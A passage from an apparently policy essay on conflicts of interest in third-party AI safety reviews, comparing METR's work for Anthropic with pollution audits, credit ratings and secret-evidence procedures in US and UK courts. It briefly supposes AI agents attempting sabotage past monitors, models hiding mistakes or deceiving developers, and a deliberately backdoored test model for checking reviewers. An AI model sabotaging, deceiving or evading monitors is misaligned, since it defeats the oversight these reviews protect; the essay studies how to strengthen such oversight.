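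A reviewer who hopes to work for a developer has an obvious reason not to offend it. While METR was studying how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR disclosures cited by Bak-Coleman. He complains that the answer to AEF-1's question about employment could still be "No" for this project, because the question covers only staff who work for the developer and the evaluator at the same time. It doesn't cover a pending offer, a job that ended last month or a finished consulting contract. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

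It isn't clear which answer Anthropic would have preferred from that study. The estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed is alarming if the risks are growing equally fast, but investors might like it, and Bak-Coleman notes that the assessment came before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Leicht argues more generally in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening results can suit developers, because a model that can scheme or attack computer networks is also evidently powerful. Developers can favour such results by deciding which evaluators get access and which findings go into a system card. A job candidate might also try to impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw.

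The effect of a past job is just as hard to predict. Former employees may be loyal to their old colleagues, or may have left because they thought the company was reckless. Any shares they kept would push them towards leniency. But they also know where to look for problems, so barring them all would make reviews less well informed. It seems better to bar them only from reviewing recent employers.

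Some ties involve no money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that, under the rules for accountants, having lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as a conflict of interest, and METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves.

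METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser to METR, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, the main vehicle for Moskovitz and Tuna's giving.

Friendship probably makes reviewers more lenient, because accusing a friend of carelessness is unpleasant. But people who share an office and read the same papers also tend to share assumptions. If they all worry mainly about AI escaping human control, a reviewer among them may examine that risk very thoroughly and never think to ask about another. The report could then overstate one danger and understate another, even if nobody was trying to please a developer.

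### Do philanthropists want a particular answer?

A reviewer funded by donations instead of developers' fees still has outside influences. Infobae reports that several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into AI risk. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a small network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities start evaluation groups, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had founded the groups that monitor pollution. He says he objects to this structure and to how it looks to the public, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

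Donors who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may favour reviewers who share that belief. Even if the donors never asked for a particular result, choosing reviewers this way would tilt reviews towards alarm and towards a focus on loss of control of AI, at the expense of more ordinary harms.

METR can reply that its donors include general foundations such as Packard and Pew, and that donors have no product launch to lose if a review goes badly. In its published conclusions, METR has also usually agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which is not what a donor seeking alarming findings would want.

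This is a better answer to the criticism that donors buy conclusions than to the criticism that they choose the questions. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* recommends a wider base of funders, which would help with the choice of questions, since a foundation that cared mainly about fraud or consumer protection would probably pay for different tests.

### What readers are told

METR's conflict-of-interest policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, contains a sensible test. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The weakness is that staff have to guess what an outsider would think, when publishing the details would let outsiders decide for themselves.

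Published reports have usually left such details out. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 by developers, nonprofits and government institutes. They proposed six kinds of context that every report should include, and scored each report on each kind, giving 0 if it was missing, 1 if it was covered minimally and 2 if it was covered thoroughly. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not how good the evaluations were.

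The table gives the average scores and applies the same list to a more recent review, METR's assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

| What to report | Average score, 20 reports | METR's assessment of four companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who the reviewers are: expertise and background | 0.75 | Credits staff; its checklist omits one member's recent job at OpenAI, according to Bak-Coleman |
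| What they evaluated, and when the result expires | 1.25 | AI agents in internal use from 16 February to 16 March; METR expected its main finding to change within months |
| How they did it | 1.15 | An argument from the agents' means, motive and opportunity |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | The most capable internal models, raw chains of thought and non-public information |
| Integrity: selection, pay and conflicts | 0.15 | No pay; explains the companies' powers to redact and withdraw, and how the need for good relations affected the work |
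| Review and corrections | 1.10 | Companies saw a draft a week early; METR made minor edits and added information |

Integrity had by far the lowest average score. Only three of the 20 reports scored above zero, all from developers, and those three mostly described the terms for people who took the tests as a human comparison rather than the terms for the evaluators. The seven reports from outside bodies, including three from METR, all scored zero. Only seven of the 20 reports gave details of the access, computing or time available, and none stated what would make its findings obsolete.

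METR's 2026 assessment is a large improvement on this record, especially on integrity. But the checklist omits that Tom Cunningham, who worked on the report's evaluations and infrastructure, came to METR from OpenAI. He may have had no influence on what METR concluded about OpenAI, but readers should not have to learn about his old job from a critic's blog. Staufer and colleagues suggest that reports could give staff backgrounds in anonymous, aggregated form. For example, METR could have written that someone who built the tests had recently worked for one of the four companies.

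To judge the remaining ties, a reader would need to know the value of the free credits from each company, how much of METR's budget each large donor provides, what stakes those donors hold in AI companies, and whether any reviewers discussed jobs with a developer during the work. Most of this would fit on a page. None of it would help a competitor build a model, although a developer might prefer to keep the value of its credits private.

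## Does payment by the reviewed company bias a review, and what reduces the bias?

Disclosing that a developer paid for a review doesn't tell readers how much the payment changed it, and may do little to protect them from bias. Research summarised in Ethical Systems' *Conflicts of Interest* found that disclosure often fails to correct biased advice and can make matters worse. The best evidence on how payment affects reviews comes from other industries, where researchers could check paid reviewers' reports against someone else's.

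### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered highly polluting factories to have private auditors measure their emissions in three seasons a year and report to the state regulator. The scheme's rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, let it strike off dishonest ones, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a complete set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

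Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose about half at random and changed four things for those plants:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor;
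- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took readings at a sample of the other plants, where the old system still applied. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

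False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them than at plants that had. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that accurate reports gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution because of how the regulator punished violations. It rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more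 than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the researchers introduced them together and had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on one another. If a plant still chooses its auditor, it can look for a lenient one even when somebody else pays. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take both the fee and a bribe. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint that pay for accuracy and re-checks each had an effect of their own. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay for accuracy began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system.

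The regulator approved a similar system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the experiment. The two-year experiment was too short to show whether the benefits last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The old system was unusually bad, since auditors seem to have made up many of their readings. No published evidence suggests that AI reviewers do this, so changing who pays them would probably have a smaller effect.

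### Bond ratings and reputation

Payment had a much smaller effect in the American bond market, where rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's.

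The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it saved issuers about $51,000 a year in interest. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. Something else may have changed at S&P in 1974, but the rise occurred only where one would expect payment to matter, in bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

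Long relationships seem to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than comparable firms but were no less likely to default. Investors apparently noticed, because they paid less for those firms' bonds than the ratings alone would justify.

A bond rating is worth little to an issuer if investors don't believe it, which limits how generous an agency can be. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that payment by issuers gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities involved in the 2008 financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. The agencies therefore ranked the securities in roughly the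 right order, but all the ratings could still have been too high. That would be a serious fault in an AI review, because a release decision depends on whether the risk is acceptable, not only on whether one model is safer than another.

Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work best in markets with a few large reviewers, as AI has now. But they add that in the United States, reports did not stay reliable without regulation, even in very concentrated markets.

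### Auditors who believe their own reports

A reviewer can also be biased without knowing it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the other half, even though no real client would see the answers. The auditors' own valuations of the disputed items also leaned towards the company, but that difference was not statistically significant.

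These auditors had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after failing to expose fraud at its client Enron. The researchers thought this had made them unusually suspicious, which may be why they rejected most of the accounts. There was still a difference between the two groups.

In a second experiment, 112 people who were not professional auditors played the buyer or seller of a company, or an agent advising one of them. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value and could earn extra money for coming close to the experts' figure of $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million.

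Agents paid a fixed fee were also biased, although they gained nothing if their client got a better price. This suggests that a flat fee alone won't make a reviewer impartial. But the agents advocated for their clients throughout the experiment, which a reviewer should not do. The experiment also had only 56 agents, split among three payment schemes, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money.

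Unlike real auditors, none of the participants risked a lawsuit for a false report. Some scholars argue that this risk offsets the wish to please a client. Moore and colleagues doubt it, because an unhappy client is an immediate problem while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. The case of Arthur Andersen supports their view, since the firm suffered about the worst consequences a firm can for a bad audit, and the prospect of them had not prevented that audit.

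### What each remedy can change

A developer that chooses its own reviewer can get a lenient review without anyone lying, by picking a reviewer known to be lenient. A stricter reviewer may soften a finding for fear of losing the next contract. Even a reviewer without that fear may sincerely come to see the evidence as the client does. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. The remedies proposed for AI address different parts of the problem.

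| Remedy | Choice of a lenient reviewer | Fear of losing the next contract | Sincere but slanted judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | Prevents it only if the fund also chooses the reviewer | Reviewer has to please the fund instead | Little effect |
| Compulsory levy | Same as a pooled fund | Same, but a company can't stop paying | Little effect |
| Assignment by a third party | Prevents it | Removes most of it | Reviewer feels less like the developer's adviser |
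| Fixed term that can't be renewed | No effect | Removes it for that developer | Limits loyalty that grows over the years |
| Ban on other business | No effect | Protects the review from other contracts | Stops reviewers from judging their own advice |
| Re-checks of reviews | Makes lenient reviewers easier to spot | Adds a fear of being found wrong | Can expose it, if the checker does not share it |
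| Payment by insurers or customers | Prevents it if the payer chooses | Reviewer has to please the payer instead | May slant towards the payer's interests |

### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the reviewers. Their plan is inspired by Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect things such as cars and medical devices. These organisations grew out of an association that businessmen founded after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865.

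Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 the leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. A moderately thorough review costs at least $1 million, by Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate, so even the smallest of these contributions could pay for up to ten a year. Charities could add to the fund. Under this formula, a developer that rents its computing power would pay less than one that builds its own data centres, even though its models may be just as dangerous.

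An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would accept only reviewers with red-teaming experience and good security, and would keep a list of approved methods, which it could update as the technology changed. Reviewers would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Reviewers would have to stop reviewing a company after a set period. In the longer term, Koivula and Tlaie also want formal accreditation, and liability laws that give companies and insurers a financial reason to care about the quality of reviews.

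They suggest starting with the Frontier Model Forum, which already has a smaller pooled fund. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors among its supporters. The independent Meridian Institute originally administered it, but Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund itself since then. A fund that appoints reviewers would need a better plan for replacing its administrator, because otherwise the developers' own association could end up choosing who reviews its members.

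The larger problem is that developers would still control access to their unreleased models. Contributors would have to agree in advance to give access to whichever reviewer the fund sent. In Gujarat, a plant that submitted no audit risked closure, yet about 30% of plants submitted none in each year of the experiment. A purely voluntary fund would have even less power over a developer that refused access.

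A company could also leave a voluntary fund after a harsh report. If four companies contributed equally, the fund would lose a quarter of its income. A levy set by law would prevent this, though companies could still lobby the legislature to reduce it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see an argument for making AI companies pay most of the cost of evaluations, because the companies stand to gain the most from advanced AI. But the paper calls for publicly accountable bodies to play a larger part where preventing a harm is especially important and private reviewers have other incentives.

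### Two reviews for the same fee

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch at least 95% of sabotage attempts by its AI agents. A review of this claim costs $1 million no matter who chooses the reviewer. The reviewer makes 40 attempts, and the monitors miss three, a catch rate of 92.5%. The developer replies that a fault in the test caused two of the misses. Excluding those two attempts, the monitors caught 37 out of 38, or about 97%, which would meet the claimed rate. The evidence for the fault is ambiguous, and three of the five qualified reviewers would accept the developer's explanation.

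If a third party chooses the reviewer at random, there is a 40% chance that the reviewer will reject the claim. If the developer chooses, and knows from earlier reports which reviewers tend to accept such explanations, the chance could be zero, even though the reviewer it picks would be sincere.

Suppose instead that the developer mistakenly hires one of the two stricter reviewers. That reviewer knows that another $1 million contract may depend on this report, and the ambiguity gives her a respectable reason to change her mind. A reviewer chosen by lot has much less to lose, because the developer has no say in her next assignment.

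Assignment does less to prevent reviewers from sympathizing with the developer. Either reviewer might spend three months in the developer's offices, hearing the engineers explain why the test was faulty, and come to agree with them. A re-check would be more useful, because someone else could correct the suspected fault, repeat the two attempts and see whether the monitors catch them.

### Too few reviewers for a lottery

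In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the state, and they offered to do more assigned audits than there were plants. AI has far fewer competent reviewers, and Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* describes the field as dramatically under-resourced. Suppose four organisations can properly test whether a model deceives its developer. If one has just hired someone from that developer, another has a rival developer as an investor, and a third is busy, only one can be assigned.

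Widening the pool to include weaker reviewers could make reviews worse. A specialist might find 80% of the serious faults but leave a quarter of those out of the report in the hope of being hired again. The public would then learn about 60% of the faults. An independent reviewer who found only 40% and reported them all would be more honest, but the public would learn about fewer faults.

Until there are more specialists, it would make sense to assign different parts of a review in different ways. Many firms could check whether a company ran the tests it had planned, so a lottery would work for that part. For the harder technical questions, the fund could appoint the most suitable specialist without asking the developer to choose. It could also form teams from several organisations, so the result would depend less on any one of them.

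Developers may have good reasons to object to a particular reviewer, such as poor security. The fund could let them reject one name from the list, as parties to an arbitration sometimes can, but even one rejection can bias the choice of reviewer. In the example of the monitors, the developer would reject one of the two strict reviewers, and the chance of an adverse report would fall from 40% to 25%. It would be better to check every reviewer's security before the draw and require a reason for any later objection.

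Assignments should also be long enough for reviewers to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing. METR's experience at Anthropic also supports longer assignments, since its understanding of the company's research was still changing after weeks of access.

### Terms and other business

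A fixed term protects a reviewer only if the developer can't end it early or offer to renew it. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because plants chose each new auditor and could choose another lenient one. After the Enron scandal, the United States considered making companies change auditors regularly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, supported the idea, but it was not adopted. Britain requires listed companies to rotate auditors, and Koivula and Tlaie want a similar rule for AI. With only three or four reviewers available, the same organisations would mostly take turns, and each would have to learn a new company's systems every time.

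The case for banning other business with the reviewed company is stronger. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron in consulting fees while auditing its accounts, and American law now restricts the other services that auditors can sell to their clients. The laboratory agents' private estimates were still biased after they advised one side, even when their fee was fixed. An organisation that helps a developer correct its models, as Goodfire does for OpenAI, should therefore not review whether those corrections worked. However, a firm allowed to sell only reviews depends on them for its whole income, so a ban would work best if someone other than the developer assigned the reviews.

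### Checking the reviewers

Re-checks are the only remedy in the table that can reveal whether a review was wrong, and they don't have to be frequent. If a reviewer hides a problem in every report and each report has a 20% chance of a re-check that would find it, the reviewer has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being caught at least once in five reports.

Whoever checks a reviewer's work should not have to please the reviewer's client. Griffin and Tang (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that was more involved in winning business. In the Gujarat experiment, the engineering colleges that checked the auditors' work were not allowed to audit the plants in the experiment, so they were not competing with the auditors for that work. Government institutes could check reviews of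 AI, since they already run many of the same tests and do not sell reviews.

But pollution is easier to re-check than AI risk. Two people who measure the same chimney properly should get similar numbers, but two careful experts can disagree about whether a model's hidden reasoning is dangerous. If the developer kept the exact version of the model and the software around it, checkers could repeat a sample of the tests and show that a reviewer had misreported a result. It would be harder to show that the reviewer had drawn the wrong conclusion from correct results.

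Paying AI reviewers for accuracy is risky for the same reason. If accuracy means agreeing with a second reviewer, each has a reason to give the conventional answer. One alternative is to test reviewers on problems with known answers. This follows a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A fund could train a small model with a hidden backdoor, or remove a bad result from a set of practice logs, and see which reviewers notice. This would measure skill and diligence without requiring agreement on how dangerous a real model is. However, a reviewer who recognised the test might work unusually hard on it.

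### Insurers and customers

Having the users of a review pay for it may not remove bias, because they may not want the truth either. Fazeli (2020) found, in the unpublished draft *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds that are rated as risky, so they benefit if a risky bond has a good rating. A business that has built its products around an AI model might similarly prefer a reassuring report to one that could lead to the model's withdrawal.

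An insurer has a better reason to want an accurate review, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. It could choose the reviewer and charge less for a model that passed. But if a policy covers losses up to $1 billion, the insurer has no direct financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $2 billion or $200 billion. Koivula and Tlaie also point out that AI failures could harm people around the world at once, which makes them much harder to insure than car accidents. Insurers could therefore pay for reviews of ordinary, fairly frequent harms, such as leaks of customer data, but a fund or levy would still have to pay for reviews of catastrophic ones.

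## How do courts and intelligence oversight bodies let outsiders judge secret evidence?

Courts in spying and terrorism cases often rely on evidence that the person affected is not allowed to see. The United States and the United Kingdom let a few outsiders read some of it. Outside lawyers and technologists advise the American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. In British closed hearings, security-cleared barristers called special advocates argue for people who are excluded from the hearing. The UK also has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who reports on how the terrorism laws are working and can read secret material.

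| | US court advisers | UK special advocates | UK Independent Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The court's judges | A government law officer, usually the Attorney General | The Home Secretary |
| Who pays? | The court, at a rate it sets | The government | The government |
| What may they see? | What the judge considers relevant | The secret evidence in the case | Secret documents, with the government's cooperation |
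| Whom may they tell? | The judge, and other advisers if the judge agrees | The judge and the government's lawyers | Parliament and the public, leaving out the secrets |
| What can they do? | Argue the points the judge has set | Challenge the evidence and the need for secrecy | Recommend changes |

### Advisers to a court that hears one side

Normally only the government's lawyers appear before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose 11 judges sit in secret. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance, President Obama said that someone should argue the other side in suitable cases. Congress created that role in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The role is that of an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court, who advises a court without being a party to the case. The first amicus was Preston Burton, whom The Intercept (2015) described as a criminal defence lawyer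 known for his work with accused spies. *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021) covers the first five years under the Act.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the presiding judges to choose at least five people with expertise in fields such as privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. A judge must appoint one of them when a request raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. In any other case, the judge may bring in an adviser, such as one who can explain a technology.

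The adviser sees only what the judge considers relevant, needs a security clearance, and has no right to privileged government material. In its *Order Appointing Amicus Curiae and Briefing Order* (2016), for example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, an appeal court, listed the documents in an exhibit, told its clerk to make them available, and applied the same security rules to the adviser as to its own staff. The adviser did not have to negotiate access with the government, whereas METR has to negotiate it with a developer.

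Congress has twice changed the role of the courts' outside advisers, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Designation of judges*. In 2018 it expressly allowed the courts to pay them. In 2024 it required the court to appoint an adviser for its reviews of Section 702, unless an appointment would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. Section 702 lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The 2024 change also limited advisers to the issues the judge identifies, so they have no right to raise other problems they notice in the papers.

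Advisers take part in few cases. In 2024 the court received 352 applications, and it and the appeal court appointed advisers seven times, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Judges still demanded changes without advisers' help. They modified or partly refused about a quarter of the surveillance and search requests they decided that year. In 2025 they modified, partly refused or rejected 100 of 257 requests, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

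A judge can correct only the faults that are visible in the papers filed with the court. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, all of which the court had approved. An outside adviser asked about a point of law would probably have missed the errors too, because finding them required access to the FBI's own files.

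Since 2024 the court has had to assign a lawyer to look for weaknesses in applications that target Americans and recommend whether to approve them. The law doesn't require this lawyer to come from outside the court. The lawyer also starts from the government's application, much as METR started from Anthropic's risk reports, so they can easily miss anything the government left out.

For AI, the most useful feature of this system is that the government does not choose the advisers who question its requests. People can still dispute the appointments. The court added two lawyers to its list in February 2026, and Republican members of Congress called the choice of one, Jennifer Daskal, "insane" because of her ties to a disinformation board under President Biden, according to Fox News' *House passes reauthorization of FISA without warrant rule*. A body that appointed AI reviewers would probably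 face similar complaints about the reviewers' past jobs and donors.

It would also need to decide how long they could serve. A judge can sit on the surveillance court for up to seven years, but the law sets no limit for advisers. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae* lists ten people, three of whom have served since November 2015. Those three must know the subject very well, but they have also had more than a decade to get used to the government's way of arguing.

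### A ruling that missed its deadline

An adviser can help a court reach a critical conclusion that the public never reads. The court appointed advisers for its 2025 review of Section 702, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has published the resulting opinion. The next opinion, signed on 17 March 2026, was still secret in late November.

The court reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the required approval and records, but allowed the surveillance to continue for another year. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* says the government had until 13 September to declassify the opinion or publish a summary of its legal conclusions, and did neither. Eight days after the ruling, a government fact sheet reported 98.9% compliance in the FBI's searches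 for Americans' messages. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets issued that month mentioned the court's criticism.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the opinion on 24 November. Outsiders can do little except sue when the government controls the release of a ruling about itself. An AI developer that controlled the only publishable version of a review could likewise advertise its good results and delay the rest. A safer arrangement would let the reviewer write the public summary, settle any redactions with the developer before a fixed date, and then publish it.

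### The advocate who cannot ask

British judges can exclude secret evidence from a case, so that neither side can use it. Tomkins's *Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* discusses this older method alongside the closed material procedure. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021) explains that in a closed material procedure, the government relies on the evidence without showing it to the other party, and a special advocate tries to reduce the unfairness. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* extended the procedure to civil claims in general.

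Leaving secret evidence out of a case can be worse for a person than having it considered at a closed hearing they cannot attend. In a group of cases about refusals of British citizenship, a judge concluded that a closed hearing was the only realistic alternative to the applicants "simply losing".

The government has a large part in choosing and supporting the special advocates who oppose it. A law officer, usually the Attorney General, appoints them. In the High Court case *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2008), the Treasury Solicitor, who headed the government's legal department, instructed the Home Secretary's barristers, while a separate support office under the Treasury Solicitor instructed the special advocates. The arrangement would be similar if an AI developer's legal department chose and paid its auditors.

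The government pays the advocates, but they have repeatedly criticised the system in public, so the pay does not seem to have made them timid. They are barristers with other clients, and a judge hears their arguments and decides the case. An AI reviewer that depends on a few developers for access has less protection against pressure from those developers.

The Court of Appeal described the advocate's job in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009). The advocate takes instructions from the excluded person before seeing any secret evidence, then tests that evidence, argues for the release of more documents, and considers whether the person should receive a "gist", a summary without the secret details.

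Once advocates have read the secret evidence, they need the court's permission to discuss the case with the person they represent. Suppose the secret evidence is a report that a man met a terrorist in a café on 3 May. He may have been in hospital that day, but his advocate can't ask him without permission, and the government's lawyers will see her question and may object to it. The man can still write to her through his own lawyer, but she may only acknowledge receiving his letter.

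### Enough to answer the case

In *A v United Kingdom*, decided in February 2009, the European Court of Human Rights considered how much Britain had to tell foreign terrorism suspects it had detained without trial. The court accepted that a special advocate could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if the suspect knew enough to give the advocate useful instructions. If the government alleged that a man had attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he could offer an alibi without learning who had informed on him. If it gave him only general accusations and kept the decisive evidence secret, the hearing was unfair.

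Four months later, nine judges applied this to British control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews on terrorism suspects who had not been convicted. UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others* recounts that this was their second attempt to decide how much the government had to disclose. They ruled that a suspect must know enough about the case against them to give the advocate "effective instructions", according to Inner Temple Library's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009).

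The House of Lords held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) that this minimum applies however strong the secret evidence looks, because evidence can seem conclusive until the accused person explains it. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, thought the European ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system, but he felt bound to follow it. The Home Secretary later withdrew the orders against two of the three men instead of disclosing more.

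So the government can still keep a secret under this rule, but doing so puts it at a disadvantage. In 2011, in a case about an immigration official who had lost his security clearance, the Supreme Court held that the same minimum does not apply to every kind of claim.

A similar rule for AI would set a minimum of information that could not be redacted. The public summary might have to state which claim the reviewer checked, what kind of evidence supported it, and what the reviewer could not see. Like the man with the alibi, outside scientists might then see a reason to doubt the evidence that neither the developer nor the reviewer had thought of.

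Outsiders may need to see very little of the secret evidence to judge it. For example, METR found a flaw in Anthropic's employee survey that anyone could see by reading the answer options, without learning what any employee said. A developer could refuse to disclose even that much, but then it should not be able to cite the review in support of a release.

### What the advocates complain about

The 2013 Act required the government to appoint someone to review closed hearings as soon as reasonably practicable after five years, according to the *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure*. The five years ended in June 2018, but the government did not announce its choice, the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, until February 2021, as the Society of Conservative Lawyers complained. In 2021, 33 special advocates sent the review a joint submission. One of them wrote in UK Human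 Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) that between them they had experience of every case under the Act. In December 2021, when the review was nearly finished, the government had still not published its own submission.

Special advocates had already set out many of their objections in 2011, in response to a government consultation. Besides the ban on communication, they complained that they had no practical way to call witnesses, and that the government often disclosed material too late for them to use it properly. Courts could rely on second-hand or third-hand reports. The advocates also had no searchable collection of earlier secret judgments, so they could not easily find out how judges had handled the same argument. They concluded that the closed procedure was inherently unfair.

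Some of these complaints would apply to AI reviewers who work in isolation. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a secret training method teaches a model to hide its mistakes. A university researcher may have seen the same effect in a smaller model, but the reviewer can't describe the method to her. The developer's engineers can answer questions, but they have a stake in the answer. A reviewer may also need the developer's approval to talk to them, as Apollo does with many of OpenAI's engineers.

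The American surveillance law offers a partial solution. It lets an adviser discuss a case with other advisers on the court's list if the judge permits it. An AI reviewer could similarly consult a few specialists who had already accepted the same confidentiality rules. A confidential archive of past reviews would also help by showing reviewers whether a similar safety argument had failed at another company. Developers would reasonably worry about storing all their secrets in one place, so the archive might have to contain only the arguments and the faults reviewers found in them.

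### A reviewer who reports to Parliament

The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation has much more freedom to speak. Under the Terrorism Act 2006, the Home Secretary appoints the Reviewer to examine how the main terrorism laws work in practice and must lay the Reviewer's reports before Parliament. The Reviewer has a high security clearance but no legal power to demand documents, so access depends on the government's cooperation.

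That gives the government some control over who sees what. Before Parliament passed the 2013 Act, the Home Secretary showed the Reviewer secret material meant to demonstrate that closed hearings were needed in civil claims, but refused to show it to some special advocates. A joint committee of the Commons and Lords said it was disappointed because it thought letting the advocates see the material would have given Parliament the best available evidence on whether the change was necessary. The committee remained unpersuaded by the government's case.

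In *Justice and Security oral evidence* (2013), David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, discussed involving a special advocate. He accepted that an advocate could bring out weaknesses in the Home Secretary's account, but thought the most reliable way to do this was "with a real case in front of a real judge". AI developers have no such court before a release, but they could give a second reviewer the same evidence as the first and ask that person to argue against the first reviewer's conclusion.

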